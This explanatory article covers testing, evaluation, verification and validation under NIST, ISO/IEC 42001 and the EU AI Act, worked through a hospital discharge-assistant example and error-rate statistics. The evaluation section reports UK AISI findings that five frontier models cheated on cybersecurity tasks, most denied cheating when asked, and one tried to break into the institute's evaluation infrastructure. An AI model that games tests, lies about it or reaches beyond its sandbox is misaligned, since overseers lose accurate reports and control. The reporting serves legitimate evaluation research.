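# Evaluation, verification and validation in AI governance frameworks

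## What AI governance frameworks are, and what testing, evaluation, verification and validation mean

An AI governance framework is a law, standard or policy that assigns duties for developing, releasing and overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It specifies who must assess a system's risks, who may approve its release, what records they must keep, and who is accountable for any harm. Some frameworks bind every company that sells into a market, while others are guidance that organisations adopt voluntarily, often because their customers ask for it.

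Carrying out such duties well requires knowing how the system behaves. People learn this by testing, evaluating, verifying and validating it, four activities that US agencies abbreviate as TEVV. The four words are near-synonyms in everyday English, but engineers give them separate meanings and other professions use them differently again. The amount of work a company must do to meet a demand for "validation" can therefore vary greatly, depending on whose meaning applies.

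### Three frameworks, and two things they ask for

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Organisations use it to arrange their work under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and NIST issues no certificates for following it. The agency had decades of measurement practice to draw on. NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* traces its work on AI systems to the late 1960s, when it began evaluating automated fingerprint identification. The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence", as it does in other recent US documents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use that name for AI but left the legal definition unchanged.

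The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management system standard, so its requirements cover how an organisation runs its AI work, from assigning roles to reviewing incidents. It lets the organisation decide how accurate or safe each product must be. A company can hire an independent certification body to audit it against the standard and receive a certificate if it passes.

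The EU AI Act is a law that entered into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. The Act bans a few practices, including certain kinds of social scoring, and places heavy duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether a person is creditworthy. These providers must run a risk management system under Article 9. Before they put a system on the market, they must also complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements.

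Risk management means finding out what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how harmful it would be, deciding what to do about it, and later checking whether the measures worked. Certification is a written attestation by a third party, someone other than the seller or the buyer, that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. People often call a provider's own signed declaration "self-certification", although no third party has attested to anything. Risk managers and certifiers both need evidence. A manager who calls a failure rare should have a measured failure rate, and a certifier who attests that a system is accurate needs an accuracy figure and the method used to obtain it.

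### The four terms

NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future international standard on TEVV, defines the four activities and explains how they relate. It defines evaluation, the broad concept, as determining whether, or how far, a target meets a set of numerical or qualitative criteria, using a clear and documented method. A company that compares software vendors to find the best one for its needs is evaluating, and so is an assessor who decides whether an AI system conforms to a standard. Evaluation differs from opinion because the evaluator has written down the criteria and the method, so that someone else can dispute them.

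Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Verification checks whether what the developers produced meets the specification they started from. In NIST's example, a software provider wants to confirm that its AI system meets a client's specifications. Validation checks whether the product meets the requirements of its intended use, as when an organisation buying an AI system finds out whether it serves the organisation's business needs. According to NIST, whoever validates a system has to know the use, the context and the needs of the organisation that will own it, whereas a verifier can work from the specification alone.

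Testing is one method of evaluation among many, and NIST defines it the most narrowly. A test measures one or more characteristics using a specified, repeatable procedure, such as scoring how many inputs from a fixed dataset a system answers correctly, or sending it many queries at once to see how it performs under load. To test for an abstract quality, evaluators must first operationalise it, which means turning it into something they can measure. For example, an evaluator could break user satisfaction down into metrics that a computer collects automatically. They could also leave the idea abstract and survey users, though this would be less precise.

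Verification and validation are purposes, while testing is a technique, so the same work can be both testing and verification, or both testing and validation. For example, an engineer who runs a scripted test to see whether a program meets its specification is both testing and verifying it. An engineer can also verify a program without tests, for instance by checking its design documents against the requirements. Readers therefore learn little from the statement that a system passed its tests unless they know what the tests were for.

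### Where verification and validation come from

NIST credits its wording for verification and validation to ISO 9000, the quality-management standard first published in 1987. The current ISO 9000 defines both as confirmation through objective evidence. Verification confirms that a thing fulfils its specified requirements, and validation confirms that it fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework quotes the ISO 9000 definition of validation. The wording in the 2025 outline is closer to ISO 9001, the companion standard used to certify companies, which requires verification and validation "activities" among its controls on design and development. The difference is small but matters because a confirmation is a result backed by evidence, whereas a company can conduct and record an activity and still not know whether the product works.

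Software engineers had drawn the distinction before ISO did. Around 1980 the American engineer Barry Boehm expressed it as two questions that textbooks still repeat, "Are we building the product right?" for verification and "Are we building the right product?" for validation. Boehm was writing about requirements and design documents, where a mistake costs far less to correct than it does in finished software. The *Guideline for Lifecycle Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software* (1983), which NIST issued under its former name, the National Bureau of Standards, spread the work across a program's life, from defining the requirements through design, programming and installation to operation and maintenance.

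Systems engineers, who build things like aircraft and satellites out of many interacting parts, verify and validate at every stage. In a diagram from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, engineers ask whether they have defined the requirements correctly (verification) and whether they are building the right thing (validation). They ask both questions again about the design and the finished system. This guards against building a system that perfectly matches a bad specification, a failure that verification alone cannot reveal.

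### A hospital assistant as an example

In a hypothetical example, a hospital buys an AI assistant that reads a patient's electronic record and drafts the discharge summary. This letter tells the patient's family doctor what the hospital found, what it did, and which medicines the patient now takes. A hospital doctor edits the draft and signs it. One requirement in the assistant's specification is that every dose in the draft match the dose in the patient's record.

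The hospital evaluates the assistant by measuring its error rate. It first decides what counts as an error (certainly a wrong dose, probably a missing follow-up appointment, but perhaps not clumsy phrasing), then asks two pharmacists to compare a sample of drafts with the records. If it also fixes the sample at 500 past hospital stays and settles the software version and scoring rules in advance, so that another team could repeat the exercise, that part of the evaluation is a test. Interviewing ward doctors about the omissions that worry them would also be evaluation, but not testing.

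Verification checks whether the assistant meets its specification, without questioning the specification itself. A pharmacist or a script can do this away from the ward by comparing every dose in every draft with the record and counting any mismatch as a failure. Validation tests whether doctors who use the assistant make fewer mistakes in the summaries they sign than doctors who write without it. The hospital can learn this only by observing doctors at work, when some are tired and most are interrupted.

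Verification and validation can give different results. Suppose a patient stops taking a blood thinner on the third day of the stay, but no one updates the record. The assistant copies the drug and dose exactly from the record, so the draft passes verification, but the family doctor receives a dangerous instruction. Drafts can also be accurate but so long and fluent that doctors sign them unread and leave out details they would have remembered to add if they had written the letter themselves. Conversely, if the assistant writes "0.5 g" where the record has "500 mg", a strict script reports a mismatch that would not trouble any doctor.

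The knowledge needed for this work is also split among different parties. NIST points out that a model's developer understands the model in depth but seldom knows how resellers and end users will use it, while the end user knows the context but lacks the developer's technical insight. The company that sells the discharge assistant can verify doses before delivery, but it cannot validate the assistant for a hospital whose records and staffing it has never seen. The hospital, in turn, may be unable to find out why the drafts go wrong.

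### General-purpose models and the missing specification

A product like the discharge assistant would most likely run on a large language model (a general-purpose program that produces text) that its vendor licenses from another company. The system includes the model, the software that fetches the record, any filters on the output, and the screen on which the doctor edits. In its comments on the outline, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that several large AI developers support, asked NIST to distinguish the model from the system. It argued that deployed systems usually add safeguards to the model and so behave differently from it, and that evaluators can assess some risks only in the finished application.

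The Forum's other main point concerns the definitions themselves. A program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays has a narrow range of inputs and outputs, people understand its risks, and writing requirements for it is fairly easy. A general-purpose model accepts almost any text and may produce almost any text, and its developers cannot list its capabilities in advance. The Forum concluded that such models need separate guidance in the standard, and it recommended its own technical reports as material. The Forum's members build these models and have an interest in who writes the rules for them, but the difficulty follows from NIST's definitions regardless of who raises it. A general-purpose model has no complete specification, so an engineer can verify it only against the parts that someone has written down. It also has no single intended use, so there is no single setting in which to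 validate it. The discharge assistant has a specification and a use, which makes it much easier to assess in that respect.

### Other meanings of the same words

Machine-learning engineers usually split their data into three parts. They train a model on the training set, use the "validation set" to compare versions and adjust settings, and keep the test set for a final measurement. Since they pick the version that scores best on the validation set, that score tends to overstate the model's performance. This is not validation in NIST's sense, because it involves no users and no real setting. A vendor could truthfully write that it had "validated" the discharge assistant on 10,000 summaries, and a hospital could reasonably but wrongly take this as evidence that the assistant suits its wards. The EU AI Act uses both senses. It defines "validation data" in the machine-learning sense, while its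 article on quality management requires providers to have "test and validation procedures" for the system itself.

NIST regards some of these overlaps as harmless. In machine learning, "test data" means inputs that the model did not see in training, which NIST accepts as long as readers can tell the phrase from testing as an evaluation activity. Engineers on one team probably can, but this is less certain when a vendor's documents go to a buyer or a regulator. NIST is stricter about "red teaming", the practice of having people attack a system to find its faults, because some AI uses of the term conflict with each other and with its use in other fields.

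In 2011, US banking regulators issued guidance that defined "model validation" as work intended to verify that models are "performing as expected, in line with their design objectives and business uses". Under NIST's definitions, checking a model against its design objectives is verification and checking it against its business uses is validation, so a bank's validation report may cover both. The regulators also expected validators to have a degree of independence from the model's developers, which NIST's definition of validation does not require.

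The terms vary even within ISO. In the ISO/IEC 17000 family, which covers conformity assessment, verification means confirming that a claim is true, typically a claim about something that has already happened, and validation means confirming that a claim about a future use or outcome is plausible. NIST's outline takes its definition of testing from this family but its definitions of verification and validation from ISO 9000. Mixing the two sources matters for certification because certifiers work under the 17000 standards. The Frontier Model Forum asked NIST to state whether the future standard would cover TEVV for conformity assessment and, if so, to align it with guidance from CASCO, the ISO committee responsible for the 17000 family.

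The term "validity" also causes confusion. The AI Risk Management Framework uses "valid and reliable" to describe an AI system, while the TEVV outline uses validity and reliability to describe the method for assessing the system. Construct validity, for example, is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. If a hospital counted spelling mistakes in discharge summaries and reported the count as a measure of patient safety, the test would be repeatable but have poor construct validity.

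In arms control, verification means checking that a state keeps to a treaty, for example by counting missiles or measuring nuclear material. Researchers who propose international agreements on AI use the word in the same way when they discuss how one government could confirm that another is not training a forbidden model. Verifying an AI system against its specification also compares facts with a written commitment, but treaty verification examines the conduct of a party that may be hiding something. An inspector could confirm full compliance with a treaty without learning whether any AI system works as its specification requires.

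Some research on AI governance uses "verification" more broadly, to mean any way outsiders can check a developer's claims. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) lists third-party auditing among the mechanisms that support "verifiable claims", and other writers count certification as verification too. This usage combines producing evidence with reviewing it. An auditor may examine a company's procedures, and a certifier may attest to them, without anyone running the system. Under the broad definition, a framework that required only a certificate of good management would already include verification, and the claim that frameworks need verification would be true by definition. The claim could be false under NIST's narrower definition, so it is worth investigating.

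### The state of NIST's draft standard

NIST's definitions are provisional. The outline is part of a pilot project, announced in March 2025, to produce "zero drafts", which are full preliminary texts that NIST gives to the organisations that write formal standards. NIST wanted to speed up standards writing, which often takes years, and to involve people who do not normally sit on standards committees. The public could comment on the TEVV outline from 15 July to 12 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert (2025), a service that tracks technology regulation.

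After the outline, NIST plans to produce an initial draft, take further rounds of comment, and submit the text to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States on SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI standards. If SC 42 takes up the proposal, its national members will negotiate the content, and NIST expects to have no more influence over the result than an ordinary contributor. The standard would give organisations a general framework for choosing suitable methods. It would not prescribe particular tests, because NIST considers the field too unsettled.

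Progress on the TEVV draft has been slow. In the slide presentation *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI standards and guidelines group, said the agency was still working to turn its outlines and the comments on them into concrete text. On 29 May 2026 NIST announced a task group for the TEVV draft within its AI Consortium, a body of outside organisations that collaborate with the agency on measurement. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the consortium's work should resume in earnest in August 2026. The companion draft, on public documentation of models and datasets, had by then reached its first full public version. A NIST project page updated on 14 August 2026 still listed the TEVV text as a "draft outline".

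NIST has meanwhile released a separate draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), which sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment to fit an organisation's own objectives. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026, and its first request was for advice on how to define and use the terms testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

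## Risk management: turning risks into requirements that can be tested

Organisations usually track risks in a risk register, a table with one row for each hazard. Each row records the hazard's likelihood, the severity of the harm, what the organisation is doing about it, and who is responsible. For the hospital's discharge assistant, one row might read "wrong dose in summary; likelihood 2 out of 5; severity 5 out of 5; doctor checks every draft". A committee can fill in that row without anyone having run the assistant. The likelihood score is then an opinion, perhaps from people with long experience of prescribing errors, and the hospital cannot tell from the register whether it is right.

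### From a hazard to a decision

The hospital can replace the 2 with a measurement by running a test. It first names the hazard, which here is that a family doctor continues a patient on the wrong dose because the summary stated it. It derives a requirement from this hazard, in this case the one already in the assistant's specification, that doses match the record. It then chooses a measurable criterion, such as the share of drafts with at least one dose that differs from the record in amount or frequency, treating "0.5 g" and "500 mg" as equal. Finally, it sets a threshold, the largest share it will accept, and runs the test.

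Testing the assistant manages the risk only if the result can change the hospital's decision. If the share is below the threshold, the hospital can release the assistant to its wards. If the share is above it, the hospital can ask the vendor for a change, such as having ordinary software copy doses from the record so that the language model never writes them, and then test again. If the changes do not help, it can refuse the product.

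Mistakes early in this chain carry through to the end. If nobody thinks of patients whose records are out of date, no requirement covers them and no tester looks for them. It also matters that the threshold is set before testing, because a hospital that has already seen an error rate of 2% can easily persuade itself that 2% is acceptable.

Naming the hazard is harder for general-purpose models. The Frontier Model Forum told NIST that AI companies' "frontier AI frameworks", their policies for managing the gravest risks from advanced models, often involve far more sophisticated threat modelling than other AI risk management. Threat modelling means working out who might cause a harm, by what route, and where they would need help. For example, evaluators need to know which steps in making a biological weapon an untrained person would fail at before they can test whether a model helps with those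 steps. Questions on textbook biology would be much easier to write and score, but evaluators would learn little about the hazard from the answers. The Forum also pointed out that such harms could be irreversible and arrive quickly, so developers cannot wait for incidents to happen before estimating how likely they are.

### What a test adds to an estimate

Suppose the hospital's pharmacists guess that the assistant states a wrong dose in somewhere between 0.1% and 5% of summaries, which is 10 to 500 errors in every 10,000. That range is too wide to settle what the hospital should do. The signing doctor's check might be enough protection against 10 errors, but with 500 the hospital would want a pharmacist to read every summary, or would not buy the assistant.

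The hospital then tests 1,000 drafts and finds a wrong dose in 4, a rate of 0.4%, or 40 errors in 10,000 summaries. Another 1,000 drafts would probably contain a slightly different number, so a statistician would also report a 95% interval, here about 0.11% to 1.02%, or 11 to 102 errors in 10,000. If the true rate were at the upper end, a sample of 1,000 would contain four or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the lower end, the sample would contain four or more only 2.5% of the time. The calculation assumes that the drafts are a fair sample of the hospital's work and that one error does not make another more likely. A larger sample would usually narrow the interval.

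The lower end has hardly moved, from 10 errors to 11, while the upper end has fallen from 500 to 102. The hospital has gained evidence against the worst cases in its own guess.

Whether the assistant passes depends on a rule the hospital should already have written down. If the threshold was 1%, the measured rate of 0.4% is well below it, but the upper end of the interval is just above it. The assistant passes if the rule applies to the measured rate and fails if the whole interval must be below 1%. With three errors instead of four, the upper end would have been about 0.87%, and the assistant would have passed under either rule. Both rules are defensible, though the second is more cautious. A hospital that had not chosen between them could pick whichever gave the result it wanted.

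The test does not measure severity, because a doubled dose of vitamin D and a tenfold dose of a chemotherapy drug each count as one error. With only four errors, the hospital would do better to read each one than to calculate an average severity. The test also does not cover other hazards, such as a missing follow-up appointment or a drug that the patient has stopped taking but that remains in the record. The testers counted errors in drafts that no doctor had edited, so the number of errors that reach family doctors depends on how many the hospital's doctors catch.

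The figure also comes from testing one version of the assistant on past hospital stays. It may no longer hold after the vendor updates the model, or on a children's ward, where doctors often calculate doses by body weight. NIST regards evaluation results as time-bound, especially for AI, because a system's surroundings change and some systems change too. The hospital therefore still needs its risk register, in which it has replaced one guess with a measurement and left the other rows unchanged.

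### The four functions of the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's framework covers the same chain under its four functions. Under Govern, an organisation assigns responsibility and decides how much risk it will tolerate. This function applies throughout the other three. Under Map, the organisation describes what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025), a survey of the field, describes this work as gathering information about potential risks from all stakeholders. In the hospital's case, these would include the ward doctors, the pharmacists, the patients and the family doctors who receive the letters.

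Testing happens in the Measure function, where the organisation chooses methods and metrics for the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant. It records any risks it will not or cannot measure, along with its test sets, metrics and tools. It measures performance under conditions similar to deployment and documents how far the results apply elsewhere. NIST also wants assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. After release, the organisation tracks known risks and looks for new ones.

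Under Manage, the organisation uses these findings to decide whether development or deployment should go ahead. It also decides which risks to treat first, and arranges a way to switch the system off if it performs badly.

The framework contains no thresholds, because NIST leaves risk tolerance to each organisation. One hospital could accept wrong doses in 0.1% of drafts and another in 2%, and both could truthfully say they follow the framework. The Measure function also allows qualitative methods, which suit some risks but let a company interview a few experts, record their scores and stop there. The duty to list unmeasured risks gives some protection, because readers can see what the company chose not to measure, but NIST does not check whether anyone has made the list.

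### Article 9 and its thresholds

Article 9 of the EU AI Act makes much of this a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems. They must manage risk continuously throughout the system's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate those that could arise in normal use or foreseeable misuse. They must then adopt measures against these risks so that the remaining risk can be judged acceptable. The duty covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving users adequate technical information.

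Before putting the system on the market, providers must also test it, both to find the most suitable risk management measures and to make sure that it performs consistently for its intended purpose. They must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to that purpose. The provider must therefore set the pass mark before seeing the results, but can define it as a limit on how often the system fails, since no one can expect such a product to be right every time. The discharge assistant might not count as high-risk under the Act, but an example of such a threshold would be a limit of 1% on drafts with a wrong dose, fixed before the test.

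The Act, like NIST, lets the provider choose the metrics and thresholds. A provider could choose a lenient threshold or an easy metric, but would then have to defend that choice to whoever assesses the system. European standards bodies are writing a standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, to give providers more detail, but it was unfinished at the end of 2025.

### Controls and tests

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) tried to work out what an assessor would do to check compliance with the EU AI Act. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, they divided the Act's duties for high-risk systems into 48 sub-requirements and matched them with 66 activities. They call all of these activities "verification", in the broad sense of any check on compliance, and class each as a control or a test. Controls are process-based safeguards, such as a written policy, a log of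 decisions or a named person in charge. Tests measure how a system behaves under specified conditions.

For robustness, five of the seven activities are tests. They include stress testing with extreme loads, deliberately causing faults to see whether the system recovers, and checking calibration by comparing a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. For human oversight, all seven activities are controls. For example, an assessor confirms that a human operator can take over from the system at any time. The discharge assistant would easily meet this requirement because a doctor can edit any draft, but the hospital would need to run a test to find out whether a tired doctor notices the wrong dose and corrects it.

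Across the whole mapping, 53 of the 66 activities are controls and 13 are tests. This imbalance is not necessarily a fault, because one good test can take more work than a dozen document checks. Buscemi and colleagues also see the two as complementary, since controls establish who is accountable and tests provide empirical evidence. For example, a hospital that measured a very low error rate but didn't record which software version it tested would not know whether the result still applied after the next update.

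The activities they list for Article 9 are more troubling, because eight of the nine are controls, such as describing the system, identifying risks and planning how to report incidents. The only test is a search for anomalies and new hazards once the system is on the market. The list omits the test against predefined thresholds that the article requires before sale. The nearest equivalent is under technical documentation, where the assessor looks for performance and validation evidence that the provider can trace to requirements and risks. An assessor who relied on the risk-management list alone could therefore approve a complete process that contained no measured error rate. Buscemi and colleagues do not present the mapping as exhaustive, and others could add the missing entry. Some of its tests are also worded as checks on whether someone else has tested. Under the entry on red teaming,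 for instance, the assessor examines whether adversarial testing takes place, and could complete that check without asking how many attacks succeeded.

The team tried the mapping on a system under study with Scania, the Swedish vehicle maker. The system uses machine learning to monitor the networks inside connected vehicles for cyberattacks. The controls included letting engineers override the system's decisions during development, logging its detections and documenting who was responsible for data, design and validation. For testing, the team ran baseline models under heavy simulated traffic and attacked the system with synthetic data, including false signals in the protocol that synchronises the vehicle's clocks. If the system has low confidence in a detection, it alerts a human to check.

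The case shows how a company can connect each legal duty to evidence, but it gives little information about how well the system works. Some entries report completed work, while others are instructions to provide, for example, the detection rate and the delay under heavy traffic. The published case includes neither those figures nor the thresholds they would have to meet. It also omits the one test listed under Article 9. That is understandable for a system still in development, but it leaves only controls in the risk-management part of the example.

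### NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft

A company that accepts a duty to test still has to work out which tests to run, and NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework is a method for doing so. It contains no standard list of tests because it is meant to suit anything from simple statistical models to AI agents. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026), a risk consultant's commentary on the draft, lists the framework's four stages. An organisation first states what it wants to know and arranges the evaluation around that aim ("articulate and organize"). It then decides what to measure and builds the assessment ("define and construct"), carries it out ("apply and measure"), and works out what the results mean for the decision it faces ("synthesize and interrogate").

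NIST calls the finished assessment a "TEVV-Athlon", a set of Events and Tools that testers use to examine a system. The Events and Tools produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts that the organisation wants to measure. NIST's draft includes an example TEVV-Athlon.

A hospital could plan one for the discharge assistant in the same way. To assess medication safety, it might hold one Event in which the assistant drafts summaries for 1,000 past stays, and another in which doctors edit drafts that contain planted errors. The Tools could be a script that compares doses and a form for recording the doctors' corrections. The Blocks might be the accuracy of doses in drafts and the share of errors that doctors catch.

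The second Event would measure how often doctors miss errors, which the test of 1,000 drafts did not. If the doctors caught 30 of 40 planted errors, the hospital could estimate that they would miss a quarter of the 40 errors the assistant is expected to make in 10,000 drafts, or about ten. In the last stage, the hospital would question that estimate, because doctors who know that someone is watching probably read more carefully than usual, and planted errors may be easier to spot than the assistant's own.

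According to Marks, NIST's draft also discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target. A vendor that knew which 1,000 stays the hospital used could adjust the assistant until it made no mistakes on them, without making it safer for the next patient. NIST therefore recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation, including real-world testing. Marks also applies the warning to compliance departments, having seen organisations become very good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they had assessed the right risk. Before relying on a result, Marks would ask what the evaluators were trying to learn, why they chose those measurements, what they assumed and what they did not test.

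Marks considers flexibility part of the draft's value and hopes that organisations will not standardise it away. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), which proposes a structure running from regulation down to certification, instead emphasises standardised tools and metrics because they make assessments reproducible and therefore easier for others to accept. Many such tools already exist as open-source code libraries. A hospital choosing between two vendors needs both to take the same test, but it also needs its own test to find out whether the higher-scoring product suits its wards. A fully flexible framework would be weak by itself as a legal requirement, because a company could follow all four stages after setting only the objectives it expected to meet.

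*Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) proposes that evaluators describe the whole problem space in a structured, machine-readable form, then report how much of it they tested. This would at least make a narrow choice of objectives visible. A hospital might list its wards, drug types and kinds of error, so that anyone could see that the testers had covered adult wards but not children's wards. Software can check the declared coverage, but people still have to judge whether the evaluators described the right problem space, because a hazard missing from the description would not show up as a gap.

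### When the measure misses the aim

The weakest step in the chain is operationalisation, which turns an aim such as "safe" or "secure" into something measurable. An error here is hard to catch later, because testers can follow the procedure correctly and still measure the wrong thing. NIST gives the example of an organisation that wants to know whether its AI system is secure but examines only the model. The findings leave out the infrastructure around the model, so they do not show whether the system is secure. In the hospital, testers might spend a week trying to make the language model reveal another patient's details, fail every time and report that the assistant is secure. Meanwhile, anyone on the hospital network might be able to open the folder where the software stores its drafts, and further tests of the model would not reveal this.

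Narrow measures are often appealing because people can agree on them. Two pharmacists will nearly always agree on whether a dose matches the record, but they may well differ on whether a summary is safe. NIST describes this as a trade-off, since narrowing a concept can make its measurement more reliable, but evaluators then learn less about the system and the measurement may lose validity.

One response is to measure a broad concept in several ways. In a response to NIST, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy drew on a study that used twelve metrics for the reliability of AI agents. The study covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Using twelve metrics reduces the risk of mistaking a single score for reliability as a whole, but someone must still decide how much a good score on one makes up for a bad score on another.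 NIST's pilot of its ARIA evaluation programme combined data from expert annotators and human testers using "measurement trees", diagrams that show how lower-level results combine into higher-level ones. Critics can at least use such a tree to find where the evaluators made a questionable choice.

Evaluators can also get the concept from the people the system will affect. In *CIRCLE* (2026), stakeholders define what they care about, and before any testing starts, evaluators translate it into test methods and plans for collecting data. Family doctors might say that a summary is useless unless it explains why a medicine was changed, a point that a vendor counting dose mismatches would probably miss. Stakeholders may still disagree with each other. Hospital doctors may want short summaries and family doctors long ones, and evaluators cannot decide by measurement whose wishes should prevail.

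Some aims may not translate into testable requirements. NIST acknowledges that testing, evaluation, verification and validation may never fully address heavily debated issues, including some that concern ethical behaviour. Suppose a patient asks the hospital to leave a psychiatric diagnosis out of the discharge letter. Testers can measure how often the assistant follows the hospital's policy on such requests, but not whether the policy is right, which reasonable doctors disagree about. In the mapping by Buscemi and colleagues, both entries for ethical alignment are controls: a review of whether the design respects fundamental rights, and a check that the organisation has an independent ethics committee or officer.

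Despite this objection, a hospital should still test the parts of ethical conduct that people agree on. It can check whether the assistant ever falsely states that a patient consented, or whether it omits follow-up appointments more often for patients who speak little English. NIST wants evaluators to report what they could not measure as well as what they could. Whoever approves the assistant must use judgement to decide the remaining questions, and the hospital should record that person's name and reasons alongside the error rate.

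## Evaluation: measuring what an AI system does

People who have to act on an evaluation often see only a single number, such as "91% on mathematical reasoning". Before relying on it, they need to know which property the evaluators meant to measure, which tasks they used as a proxy for it, how they chose the individual cases, how they scored the answers, and how much chance could have affected the result. A poor choice at any of these points can make the evaluation misleading without making the number look less precise.

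In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers make these choices when they build benchmarks for large language models. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The team collected 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them further to 522. A group of 29 experts then kept the 445 articles that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered the same 21 questions about each. On the 46 articles that two experts reviewed separately, reviewers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so small differences between the review's percentages deserve little weight.

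### From a property to a score

GSM8K, one of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues use as an illustration, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It consists of grade-school math word problems, and the score is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. A buyer who reads "reasoning" in a headline therefore has evidence about school word problems, which may or may not carry over to calculating a drug dose.

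Of the articles in the review, 78.2% defined the property they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. People understand "harmlessness", for example, in many ways. In 61.2% of the articles, the property was treated as made up of several abilities. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring these separately, since an average can hide a serious weakness. If the discharge assistant nearly always gets the drug, dose and frequency right but often omits the date to stop taking the drug, its overall score for "medication accuracy" could still look good.

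Evaluators then need tasks. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-language request into a working database query. 40.7% used at least some constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Constructed tasks let evaluators control what varies between them and include situations that are rare or dangerous in real life, but they also make it easier to measure the wrong ability by accident. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format such as JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data. A model that gives the right dose but misplaces a bracket may score zero on such an item. Evaluators can find out how much this matters by testing formatting separately or by allowing a second attempt.

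The cases in an evaluation are a sample from a much larger set of possible ones. Many evaluators take whatever cases are easiest to obtain, which statisticians call convenience sampling. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles large, awkward ones. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their cases at random. A hospital could draw past stays at random from all its wards, or draw a set number from each ward so that the children's ward contributes enough cases to measure.

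Evaluators who reuse published questions also risk testing a model on material it saw in training. Its score would then partly reflect memorization, and they could not easily tell how much.

For scoring, 81.3% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which takes few resources and is repeatable but rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. Another 17.1% had a language model judge at least some of the answers. A language model can score long, open-ended text, provided someone has checked its verdicts against those of competent people.

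Even a correct scoring rule can credit a system with an ability it did not use. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cheating by five of them on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most denied it when asked. In an account of cheating in its capability tests, UK AISI described one task that staff had misconfigured, leaving it with no honest solution. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert but did no damage. The institute used an automated monitor to find cheating and treats its counts as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases. A score that counts only successes would overstate ability in every case the monitor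 missed.

### Standard errors and related items

A different sample of cases would have given a somewhat different score. If a system succeeds on a proportion p of n independent cases, the standard error of that proportion, a measure of how far such estimates typically fall from the true rate, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Suppose a model answers 85% of 400 questions correctly. The standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, runs from 81.5% to 88.5%. Another model that scores 87% on the same questions may be no better. Comparing the two models question by question usually measures the difference more precisely than comparing their totals, because both answered the same easy and hard questions. Adding questions also helps, but halving the standard error takes four times as many.

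Only 16.0% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers can often work out a rough standard error from the number of questions, but this estimate can be misleading in two situations common in safety testing.

The quick formula for a confidence interval works badly when failures are rare. In the hospital's test of 1,000 drafts, 4 contained a wrong dose. The quick formula gives a standard error of 0.2 percentage points and an approximate interval from 0.01% to 0.79%, while the exact method gives 0.11% to 1.02%. If the hospital required the whole interval to lie below 1%, it would approve the assistant using the quick formula but reject it using the exact method.

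The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but test items often come in groups. Several questions may concern the same passage, or several drafts may concern the same patient. Suppose the hospital had only 200 past stays and made the assistant write five drafts of each to reach 1,000. If a muddled record led to a wrong dose in the first draft, it would probably do so in some of the others, so the later drafts add less information. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the squared standard error by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in each group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated items to 1 for items that always succeed or fail together. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the multiplier is 3. The standard error rises from 0.20 to 0.35 points, and the 1,000 drafts give about as much information as 333 independent ones.

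### When a test finds no failures

If none of the drafts contained a wrong dose, the formula would give a standard error of zero, which would wrongly imply certainty that the assistant never fails. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate at which a test with no failures would not be very surprising. If the system fails at rate p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

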